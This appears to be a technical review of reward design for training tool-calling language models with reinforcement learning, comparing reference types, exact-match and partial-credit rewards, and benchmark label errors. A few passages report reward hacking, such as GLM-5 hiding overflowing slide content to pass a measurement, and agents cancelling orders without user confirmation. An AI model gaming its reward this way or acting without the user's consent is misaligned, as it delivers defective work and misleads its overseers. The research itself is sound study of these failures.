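# Reward design for tool-using language model agents: reference answers, exploration and generalisation

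## How tool-using language models are trained by reinforcement learning

A tool-using language model can request actions from outside software, such as a web search, a database query, a calculation or a change to a booking. Without tools, a model has only what it learned in training. Lambert gives two examples of this limitation in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*. A model without tools may give an outdated name when a user asks who is president today, though one search would settle it. It also can't move a folder of papers for a user, because it can only produce text.

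Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach language models to use tools. The model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, the reward measures how closely an attempt matches a stored example of a correct tool call or answer.

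### Tool calls and rollouts

A tool call is a short text in a fixed format, usually JSON, that names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. The model only writes this text. A separate program, the orchestrator, parses the call, runs the tool and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model conditions on when it writes the next word.

One example of a tool-use task comes from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a UK government version of a well-known benchmark. A user describes a game in which a die lands on six in 60% of rolls and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one tool, `calc_binomial_probability`, which requires three arguments: the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`.

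1. The orchestrator puts the tool's specification and the user's question into the context.
2. The model writes some reasoning: 20 trials, five successes, probability 0.6.
3. The model writes the call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and generation pauses.
4. The orchestrator runs the function and appends the result, about 0.0013.
5. The model resumes and tells the user that the chance is about 0.13%.

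A rollout is one complete attempt like this, including the calls and the tools' replies. Harder tasks repeat the middle steps many times. Lambert mentions one rollout with two calls and another with 200, and reports that a single rollout for Kimi K3, a large open model from July 2026, could span thousands. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over its next action given the context so far. Tool replies sit in the same stream of text as the model's own words, so developers mask them out of the training update. Otherwise the model would also learn to predict the weather service's replies.

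### From copying recorded calls to reinforcement learning

The older way to teach tool calling is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests paired with correct calls and train the model to reproduce each call token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Many pipelines still start with SFT because it teaches the format and basic tool selection.

SFT also trains the model to imitate recorded calls exactly. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that SFT penalises a call whose arguments are in a different order from the record, although the software would treat the two calls alike. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 500 works, makes the broader criticism that a model that has learned static patterns of tool use adapts poorly to new situations and recovers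 poorly from errors.

The change in 2025 came largely from the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers used a simple rule to reward correct final answers and did not supervise the steps in between. This approach suited tool calling because existing datasets contained correct calls but often lacked the reasoning behind them, and a rule that checks only the call does not need that reasoning. Several groups tried it on general collections of tools that year, including Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) in *ToolRL*.

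The two methods are closer than they may sound. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes both as versions of one update:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} c_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the task, $o$ is an output of $|o|$ tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $c_t$ is the weight on each token. Under SFT, the outputs come from a dataset and $c_t$ is always 1, so every recorded token becomes more likely. Under reinforcement learning, the outputs are the policy's own rollouts and the weight depends on the reward. When the weight is negative, the update makes the behaviour less likely.

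### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became the common choice for tool-calling research. Earlier practice relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several attempts at the same task. For each task it samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the current policy, scores each one to get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes an advantage for each:

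$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy attempts the die question eight times, and an exact-match reward gives 1 if the call fully matches the stored correct call and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets a larger advantage, +2.65, because successes are rarer, and each failure gets −0.38.

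The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. When the reward comes only at the end, every token the model wrote in a rollout has the same advantage. The update therefore penalises a good first call in a failed attempt along with the bad last one. Zhang, Geng and colleagues call assigning credit within long rollouts a largely unsolved problem.

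GRPO keeps each step small by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, typically at 20% either way. The upper limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token at probability 0.01, which reaches its ceiling at 0.012, and a token at 0.9, whose ceiling of 1.08 has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 28%. Many implementations also penalise drift away from the starting model.

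If all the rewards in a group are equal, every $r_i$ equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. Such a group provides no learning signal, whether all the attempts succeeded or all failed. DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. Its model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from 42 to 50 when this step was added as the last of several changes.

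Discarding uniform groups biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy tasks are the most likely to produce such groups (*Reinforce-Ada*, 2025). If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success in 66% of cases ($0.95^8$), while a group of 64, the size used in DeepSeekMath, contains none in only 4%. The scoring rule also affects how often groups are uniform, since a reward that gives partial credit for a nearly correct call can separate attempts that an exact-match reward scores the same.

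GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the group, so it depends on exploration, which is how widely the policy tries different ways of doing a task during training. DAPO's developers saw exploration shrink quickly in their early runs, with some groups containing nearly identical responses. Under a reward of 1 or 0, nothing in the formula counteracts this, because all correct rollouts in a group share one advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the objective as indifferent to how the policy spreads its probability among correct outputs, so a policy that produces one correct solution can score as well as one that produces five.

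### References and the datasets behind them

Scoring an attempt by agreement means comparing it with a stored reference. A reference call is a single tool call, with the tool's name and arguments, such as the binomial call above. A reference trajectory is a sequence of calls that solves a task, though other sequences would usually solve it too. A reference answer is the correct final answer, here about 0.0013. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an output earns the reward.

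Writing reference answers by hand becomes expensive at the scale training needs. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as the widely adopted alternative. Two synthetic datasets recur throughout the research on rewards.

One is xLAM-60k, with 60,000 single-turn examples. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, built it from 3,673 working APIs (interfaces through which programs call each other's functions). A language model received a sample of these with a few example pairs, then wrote a new user request and the call that answers it. Each pair had to pass three checks:

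- a format check, which discards calls to functions or arguments that do not exist;
- an execution check, which runs the call;
- a semantic check, in which another language model judges whether the result serves the request.

Of 40,000 attempts per model, 84% passed the checks for the strongest generator and 34% for the weakest. The calls kept as reference answers are those that ran and that a second model approved. None of the checks rules out that a different call would also have been acceptable.

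*ToolACE* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assembled 26,507 APIs, many of them synthetic, and used language models to simulate the user, the assistant and the tools. The dialogues include parallel calls, calls that depend on earlier results, and requests that need no tool. Because a model simulates the tools' replies, the correctness of a reference answer depends on rule checks, checks by other models, and human oversight of both. The pipeline also generates each assistant action several times and keeps only actions on which the attempts agree. This filters out chance errors but also favours whatever the generating model usually does.

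Both datasets were made for SFT, but reinforcement learning can reuse them with little change. For example, Zhang, Dong and colleagues split ToolACE's multi-turn dialogues into single steps, each with one target call and the earlier steps as context. Newer collections are much larger. Toucan (2025) has 1.5 million examples from real servers that expose tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, and *TOUMAII* (2026) has 4.5 million preference pairs.

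References can also be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to route tool requests between models, corrected 71 (14%) of the stored calls in ConFETTI, a set of tool-calling conversations. In one case, a user asked what their insurance covered, and the stored call fetched general policy information although a function for looking up coverage was available. Training on that item with an exact-match reward would have given the model less reward for choosing the better function.

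### The Berkeley leaderboard, transfer and reward hacking

Most studies of tool-calling rewards report results on the benchmark from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It tests single and parallel calls, multi-step tasks in which calls change the state of a simulated system, and whether the model refrains from calling a tool when none fits. For single-turn items, it parses the model's call into a syntax tree and compares the function and arguments with stored ones. This check doesn't require executing the call, so it extends easily to thousands of functions. The technique goes back to *Gorilla* (2023), which adopted it because a request often has several correct API calls and unit tests could not easily establish that two calls were equivalent.

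Overall BFCL scores from different years are hard to compare because the benchmark has changed. According to Salesforce, a partner in a later audio edition, version 1 relied on the syntax-tree check, version 2 added functions and prompts contributed by hobbyists and companies, and version 3 added multi-turn tasks. In version 4, according to EvalScope's *bfcl_v4* documentation, agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks 30%. The ordinary single-turn categories, which most resemble xLAM-60k, make up 20%, and the remaining 10% measures whether the model refrains from calling a tool that does not fit.

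Transfer is performance on tools, datasets or formats that were not in the training data. Liu, Hoang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mainly on restaurant-booking APIs that struggles to fetch stock prices. BFCL is an imperfect test of transfer for models trained on xLAM-60k, because the dataset's four categories of request are modelled on BFCL's.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Lambert gives the example of GLM-5, whose developers rewarded it for making slides with the right proportions. The model learned to hide any content that overflowed the page, so the slides met the measurement but were still defective.

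### What a reference leaves out

Comparing a tool call with a stored reference takes a few lines of code and no working tools. By contrast, Lambert puts the cost of simulated computers alone at about $3,150 for one training run of a fairly small terminal agent, and Kimi K3's training created more than 51 million simulated computers. The comparison is also automatic and follows a fixed rule. DAPO uses a rule instead of a learned reward model because policies often find ways to exploit learned reward models.

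The approach came from mathematics, where it fits well. DAPO rewrote its questions so that every answer was an integer, and any line of reasoning that reached the integer earned the reward. A reference call, however, records only one way to succeed. If the agent answering the die question had a code interpreter as well as the binomial function, it could get the same 0.0013 with two lines of Python, but a verifier that looks for the stored call would reject them. Rejecting a correct output in this way is called a false negative. In the group of eight above, the Python solution would receive the same −0.58 as the real failures, and the update would make a working method less likely.

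Dataset builders know that several tools can sometimes answer the same request. APIGen includes a category of such requests, where the model must pick the most appropriate function. Greenstein and colleagues use a language model to review the list of tools for each request and remove other tools that could plausibly answer it on their own, so that the stored call stays the intended solution. This protects the training signal, but it also means the model doesn't have to choose between workable tools, as an agent often will in a company's real software.

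## Choosing what to compare: the calls, the final state or the final answer

The designer of a reward has to decide which part of a rollout to compare with the reference before choosing a scoring formula. It could be the model's calls, the set of tools it used, the final state of a database, or the answer the user receives. Each choice rejects some correct attempts and accepts some wrong ones.

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris in Celsius. The temperature is 18 °C, and the reference call is `get_weather(city="Paris", unit="C")`. The `unit` argument is optional, and without it the tool returns Fahrenheit. The policy makes four attempts:

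- Rollout A makes the reference call and reports 18 °C.
- Rollout B calls `get_weather(city="Paris")` and reports 64 °F.
- Rollout C calls a different tool, `forecast(lat=48.86, lon=2.35)`, and reports 18 °C.
- Rollout D calls `search_news(query="Paris")`. The call is valid and runs without error, but the results are irrelevant and the user gets no temperature.

A and C serve the user, while B and D do not. The table shows which rollouts each kind of reference accepts if the comparison is all or nothing.

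| Reference | What the designer stores | Accepts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Tool name and arguments | A | Rejects C |
| Whole trajectory | Every call, in order | A | Rejects C |
| Set of tools | Tool names only | A, B | Accepts B, rejects C |
| Final database state | Expected contents of the database | A, B, C, D | Accepts B and D |
| Final answer | "18 °C" | A, C | None here |

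### What each kind of reference misses

A reference call is the easiest option to obtain, because the large synthetic datasets already contain one for every request. With a reference trajectory, each step adds another place where a correct attempt can differ from the reference. Both comparisons check only the calls, so a model that makes the reference call and then tells the user it is 28 °C in Paris earns the full reward even if the tool returned a different temperature.

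Comparing only the set of tools used ignores the order of the calls and their arguments. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to train agents that must first search a library of about 50,000 tools. Its reward includes the share of reference tools that the agent retrieves, the share that it calls successfully, and a score for the final answer. This makes sense when finding the right tool is a large part of the task. However, a reward based only on the set of tools would count a call to `get_weather` for London as correct even if the user had asked about another city.

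Comparing the final database state suits tasks that change something, such as a booking or an order. The designer needs a simulated system that can be reset before each attempt, but the agent can take any route to the right result. The best-known example is τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop by calling tools that read and change a database. *τ³-Bench*, an announcement from Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, describes the same approach for a new banking domain. Success depends on whether the agent makes the correct updates, not on how convincing the conversation sounds.

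State checks can still reject good work if they compare too much. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, which compares the state of a simulator. The official check failed 25 attempts, 20 of them because the state did not match. Some of those 20 were real failures in which the agent had omitted a required action, but in others the mismatch came from punctuation or fields irrelevant to the request.

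A more basic limitation is that a state check gives no information about read-only tasks. The Paris example doesn't change a database, so all four rollouts end in the expected state, as would a rollout with no calls. The same thing happens when the expected state is unchanged for some other reason. In one τ²-Bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the user to a human without calling the return tool. The attempt passed because the database was unchanged, as expected, and no other criterion required the return.

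Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, trained an agent on tasks in the style of τ-bench with a verifier that falls between a call check and a state check. It checks only successful calls that change the database, such as cancellations and exchanges, so the agent can look up whatever it likes in any order. The reward is 1 if the arguments of these calls completely match the stored ones and 0 otherwise. In a task that requires no database changes, the verifier has nothing to compare.

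τ-bench fills part of this gap by also checking the agent's messages for expected information. Tan and colleagues left that check out of training because its verdict depended heavily on how the agent phrased its reply. They also noticed their trained models cancelling orders without first confirming with the user. A verifier that compares only the arguments penalises this when the cancellation is wrong, but not when the agent happens to be right.

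A reference answer works best when the question has one short, stable answer. The answer in the Paris example is short but not stable, because the temperature changes from day to day. The designer would have to freeze the tool's replies or recompute the expected answer for each rollout. An answer check also accepts a lucky guess made without calling the tool. And if the task is to change something, such as issuing a refund, the agent's final answer doesn't establish that the change was made.

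A sensible starting point for a mixed set of tasks is to compare the final state when a task changes something and the final answer when the user asked for information. Many tasks need both comparisons. Comparing the calls is still useful when the designer has no working tools to run, or when it matters how the agent reaches the result.

### Why one task has several correct solutions

Rollout C is correct because two tools can answer the same question. Longer tasks have other sources of variation, and the corrections in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) give examples. The study reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and published a revised version.

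Correct attempts can differ in the order of their calls. Three independent calls, for example, can be made in six orders. In one airline task, the agent had to change a reservation's flights, passenger and baggage, and the original reference trajectory allowed only one order. Cuadron and colleagues replaced it with a list of three acceptable orders. Listing acceptable orders becomes impractical as tasks grow, so Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, store which steps depend on which. A step counts if the agent has already completed the steps it depends on, so independent steps can come in any order.

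Agents also differ in how much they look up. One may check a price twice before booking, while another may already have it from an earlier reply. Cuadron and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing the number of calls in each attempt with the number in a successful reference. Across three models, each extra mismatch in calls that change the database cut the odds of success by 55–96%. For read-only calls, the reduction was 1–19%, and in several cases it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

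This contrast is partly due to the scoring, since τ-bench compares databases and lookups cannot change a database. Even so, a reward that penalises every extra lookup would often penalise successful attempts. Abdelaziz and colleagues allow for this by permitting some extra calls. If the reference has four calls, the agent can make six without losing any reward.

The reference can contain unnecessary calls. In another τ-bench task, the stored trajectory included two flight searches and a calculation, although the agent only needed to update the number of bags. Under a trajectory reward, an agent that made only the update would have scored lower than one that also made the unnecessary calls.

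Finally, some arguments have more than one acceptable value. A search that returns at most 10 results may serve as well as one that returns at most 20. Such choices can also change the final state, so a state check can still reject an acceptable one. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to cancel and rebook a trip for three people. Cuadron and colleagues judged that bookings with 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags all complied with the airline's rules. Only a booking with no bags matched the original reference.

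### Combining trajectory and state

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, combine two kinds of reference because neither settles correctness on its own. They built 85 simulated environments with 842 tools and generated training tasks in them. For each task, a model produces several candidate solutions. The pipeline selects the best one, removes redundant calls, and marks the arguments whose values do not affect correctness, so that the comparison can ignore them. The reward is

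$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the calls match the reference trajectory, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises unnecessarily long sequences of calls. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance.

Xu and colleagues tested five values of $\alpha$ on BFCL version 3. Peak accuracy was highest, at 41.38%, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Using only the state ($\alpha = 0$) or only the trajectory ($\alpha = 1$) gave worse results. This supports combining the state and trajectory terms, at least for tasks like BFCL's. The length weight was fixed, so the test does not measure how much the length penalty contributes.

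The combination helps less with the Paris request. With $\alpha = 0.5$, no length penalty and no trajectory credit for calling a different tool, rollout A earns 1. Rollouts C and D both earn 0.5, because neither matches the trajectory and both leave the database unchanged. The state term is the same for every rollout in the group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. On a read-only task, the composite reward therefore reduces to trajectory matching, and the correct C gets the same advantage as the useless D unless the reward also checks the answer.

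### Errors in the references

Even a well-chosen comparison fails if the stored reference is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in τ-bench limited the attainable score to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. In one retail task, the reference exchanged an item for the same item, which the shop's rules forbid. In an airline task, it booked seats for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson when the user had asked for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson.

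Other counts for the airline tasks vary with what each auditor included. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the original 50 tasks. Sierra has since adopted many corrections from outside audits, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports changes to 29 of the 50 in the latest version.

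Cao separates references that contradict the company's written rules from references that pick one of several defensible readings, and counts seven airline tasks as ambiguous. One rule lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin, and another lets customers with better tickets change flights. The rules don't specify whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight. Some models tried this and others refused, but only one of the two choices matched the reference.

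Researchers disagree about whether some reference answers are wrong or just interpret an ambiguous rule. The airline's rules allow compensation for a delay after "changing or cancelling" the reservation, but some references issued a certificate without either. Cuadron and colleagues classed this as an error, while Cao treated similar references as a lenient reading of an unclear rule. Either way, an agent that defensibly withholds the certificate gets a reward of 0. In one of these tasks, all 12 attempts by three models failed.

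The drop in success on the ambiguous tasks also differs between models. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts on these tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models' success rates fell by only about five percentage points. If the ambiguous tasks were merely harder, the success rate of GPT-5, the strongest model, should not have fallen the most. However, the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only seven ambiguous tasks, and each model attempted each one four times.

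For BFCL, Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 200 attempts by one model, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40. On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, they disagreed on 11 of 112, and in eight of those the benchmark had failed a correct attempt. These figures combine wrong references with overly strict checks, so they don't measure label error alone. Sometimes both problems affect the same attempt. For example, one user asked what their remaining flights would cost after two cancellations. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and replied $708, but it failed because the verifier searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the flights the user was cancelling.

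### What a wrong reference does to training

These audits cover test sets, but training references can contain the same errors and may get less human review. Tan and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4.1 write the reference calls for their training tasks.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of learning from noisy rewards, describes how label errors cause false positives, in which a wrong output earns the reward, as well as false negatives. One bad reference can cause both. Suppose the reference for an exchange names the wrong item, and one of eight rollouts makes the same mistake while seven choose correctly. Under GRPO with an exact-match reward, the mistaken rollout gets a large advantage because it is the only one rewarded, and the update makes the seven correct ones less likely.

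The clearest experiments come from mathematics and database queries. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier findings that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier dataset were correct. Some problems had several valid answers and the dataset stored only one, much as a tool-calling dataset stores one call. After removing the correct answers, Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the wrong ones. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than after training on clean data, and no better than after training with a reward that checked only the answer's format. With only 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%.

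The wrong answers in this experiment came from the same model that Zhu and Kang then trained. The model matched them easily, receiving 149% more reward on average than it did on clean data, while its outputs became less varied. Synthetic tool-calling data could cause the same problem, particularly when the model that writes the references resembles the policy. The two models are then likely to make the same mistakes, and training reinforces those mistakes while the reward rises, so the reward curve would not show the problem.

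References that the policy rarely matches can also do harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random integers, the model ended up 6.7–27.8% less accurate than before training. One possible reason is that a rare success gets a large advantage. In their groups of 16, a single accidental match would get an advantage of +3.87.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to tool calling. The model wrote database queries over several turns and earned the reward if its query returned the same result as the stored query. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and found errors in 372 of them. They then trained five models on the original tasks and on corrected versions. Training on the original tasks gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy on a corrected test set than training on the corrected versions. Comparing results instead of query text did not make the reward reliable, because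 the stored queries themselves returned the wrong results.

Changes to the algorithm did not make up for bad labels. With half the mathematics labels wrong, DAPO and four other variants of GRPO all stayed 3.1–7.3% below plain GRPO trained on clean data, including one variant that corrects for noise and was given the true error rate. Some earlier work found that models still learn well when 40% of rewards are flipped at random. Zhu and Kang reply that random flips are a poor model of practice, where a fixed rule applies the same wrong reference every time. Random errors can partly cancel over many rollouts, but a wrong reference pushes training in the same direction whenever the task comes up.

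The remaining option is to correct the references, which is slow. The expert review by Vaghasiya and colleagues took about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, reviewing the 60,000 examples in xLAM-60k would take 10,800 hours. Single calls should be quicker to check than whole conversations, but a designer will usually have to review a sample and start with the tasks on which capable models always fail.

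## Scoring agreement with reference calls: partial credit or exact match

The two main ways to score an agent's tool calls against reference calls are an exact-match reward and a partial-credit reward, which adds up points for the parts that agree. Two groups tested both in 2025. Qian and colleagues found partial credit better, while Zhang, Dong and colleagues found exact match better.

### ToolRL's partial-credit reward

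The reward in ToolRL is the sum of a format term and a correctness term. The format term is 1 if the output contains the required fields (reasoning, then a tool call or a reply, or both) in the order the reference uses, and 0 otherwise. The correctness term compares the model's calls $P$ with the reference calls $G$ in three ways:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}, \qquad r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K_j \cap \hat K_j|}{|K_j \cup \hat K_j|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k \in K_j} \mathbb{1}[\hat v_j(k) = v_j(k)]$$

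$N_G$ and $N_P$ are the sets of tool names in the reference and in the rollout. $K_j$ is the set of argument names in reference call $j$, and $v_j(k)$ is the value of argument $k$. Symbols with hats are the equivalents for the model's call that the program pairs with call $j$. The first part measures the overlap of tool names, the second measures the overlap of argument names, and the third gives one point for every reference argument whose value the model reproduces.

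When there are several calls, the program has to decide which to compare with which. It picks the pairing with the highest total, $R_{\max}$, then divides by the highest total possible, $S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |K_j|$, and stretches the result to run from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Suppose a user wants the weather in Paris and London, both in Celsius. The reference has two calls with two arguments each, so the maximum is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points. A model that makes both calls in the opposite order still gets 7, because the program compares its Paris call with the reference's Paris call. If the program paired calls by position, neither city value would match and the model would get 5. A model that makes only the Paris call gets 4 of 7 points, for a correctness score of 0.43.

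For the single Paris request from the previous section, the maximum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. The table assumes that all four rollouts have the right format.

| Rollout | Name | Argument names | Values | Match (of 4) | ToolRL reward | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reference call | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 |
| B: `unit` missing, answer in °F | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | 0 |
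| C: correct answer from another tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0 |
| D: irrelevant news search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 0 |

Under partial credit, B scores higher than D, as Qian and colleagues wanted, because B uses the right tool and is missing only one argument. But partial credit doesn't help C, which scores the same as D and well below B.

The weight of each part also depends on the task. The tool name is worth a quarter of the points here, but only an eighth for a single call with six arguments. On calls with many arguments, most of the reward comes from copying values correctly.

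### Tool-N1's exact-match reward

Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained their Tool-N1 models with a simpler rule:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the format is correct and the call matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program parses both calls into dictionaries before comparing them, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. The tool name and every argument's name and value must match. The format condition requires reasoning in one pair of tags and a tool call in another. Only A receives any reward, as the last column of the table shows.

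### Two ablations that disagree

Qian and colleagues trained three small models with their own reward and with three coarser versions. The first coarser version makes the tool names all or nothing, and likewise the argument names of each call, but still counts values one by one. The second gives credit for a call's arguments only if the whole set is right. The third gives credit only if the complete output matches. If every version keeps the range from −3 to 3, rollout B falls from 1.75 to 1 under the first two and to −2 under the third. These are the overall scores on BFCL version 3, in per cent:

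| Model | ToolRL's reward | Names all or nothing | Arguments all or nothing | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20 | 40.71 | 37.65 | 36.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98 | 52.06 | 51.36 | 51.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10 | 39.82 | 38.62 | 35.95 |

Their explanation is that partial credit gives a richer learning signal. If the reward is strict and rarely earned, the policy gets little information about which part of a call was wrong. They support this with training curves in which coarser rewards stay lower, but the curves are weak evidence because a stricter formula gives lower scores to the same outputs.

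Zhang, Dong and colleagues ran their ablation on Tool-N1-7B, trained from Qwen2.5-7B. With an exact-match reward, the model averaged 84.82% on BFCL's single-turn calls. It averaged 83.74% with a partial reward of 0.2 for correct reasoning format, and 82.58% with a further 0.2 for the right tool name.

They attribute the difference to reward hacking, since a model given partial credit may learn to collect points for formatting and partial matches without getting the whole call right. They infer this from the scores and did not count how often the trained models produced such outputs. One result is consistent with this explanation. Adding credit for the tool name lowered accuracy from 79.64% to 76.61% on BFCL's "live" requests, which come from real users, while accuracy on the synthetic requests rose from 87.83% to 88.54%.

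The reasoning requirement mattered more than either kind of partial credit. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues kept exact match but dropped the required reasoning format, the average fell to 81.94%.

### The two studies measured different parts of BFCL

Some of the disagreement comes from what each score includes. Qian and colleagues' overall score includes multi-turn tasks and requests that no tool fits, while the average for Tool-N1 covers only single-turn requests that need a call.

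This makes a large difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which showed the biggest gap. On synthetic single-turn calls, the model scored 77.96% with the finest reward and 76.44% with the coarsest. On requests that no tool fits, it scored 56.44% and 12.24%. Most of the nine-point advantage therefore came from refraining from calls more often, and very little from making better calls. The 3B Qwen model shows a milder version of this pattern, with gaps of 2.1 points on synthetic calls and 7 points on requests that no tool fits.

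Llama-3.2-3B is the exception. Its ability to refrain hardly changed (62.23% and 61.92%), but its accuracy on synthetic calls was 74.38% with the finest reward and 52.00% with the coarsest. If only Tool-N1's categories counted, partial credit would be clearly better on one model and slightly better on two.

It isn't obvious why the credit for arguments should affect whether a model calls a tool at all. The formula doesn't cover the case where neither the reference nor the rollout contains a call. The overlap of tool names is then zero divided by zero, and the implementer has to choose a value. The 1.5B model's ability to refrain from calling tools also ranged from 5% to 57% across Qian and colleagues' other ablations. With one score per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, some of that gap could be chance.

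### Model size, data and credit for arguments

Model size is the most natural explanation for the rest. A larger model produces fully correct calls more often, so it can learn more from an exact-match reward. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that their training helped the 0.5B and 1.5B models only a little and the larger ones much more. Qian and colleagues did not run their granularity ablation on a 7B model, so the two studies share no model size.

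Three later studies each trained the same model once with each kind of reward. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B and ToolRL's 4,000 training examples. *R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on 2,500 examples from ToolACE. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) started from a 0.6B model that had learned to imitate a larger one, and drew its examples from a pool of about 128,000. The second benchmark in the table is API-Bank for *MATCH* and ACEBench for the other two.

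| Study | Model | BFCL: exact match | BFCL: ToolRL's reward | Second benchmark: exact match | Second benchmark: ToolRL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.91 | 57.73 | 60.47 | 64.32 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.72 | 54.04 | 45.27 | 55.43 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 56.74 | 51.44 | 43.17 | 61.83 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.65 | 71.57 | 73.90 | 76.27 |
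| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 64.26 | 66.26 | 69.83 | 64.23 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.05 | 48.59 | 35.70 | 40.50 |

Cheng and colleagues tested only single-turn requests, so BFCL scores are comparable only within a study. On BFCL, exact match scored higher than ToolRL's reward on the three smallest Qwen models and lower on both 7B runs, the opposite of what the size explanation predicts. On the second benchmark, ToolRL's reward scored higher in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models it had helped most in the original ablation.

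The BFCL results for the two small Qwen models in Cheng and colleagues' study are weak evidence about which reward teaches better arguments, because the models refuse so readily. After exact-match training, both correctly refused more than 98% of requests that had no suitable tool, but got only about a third of the synthetic calls right. With Qian and colleagues' coarsest reward, the same two models scored 76% and 79% on BFCL's synthetic calls.

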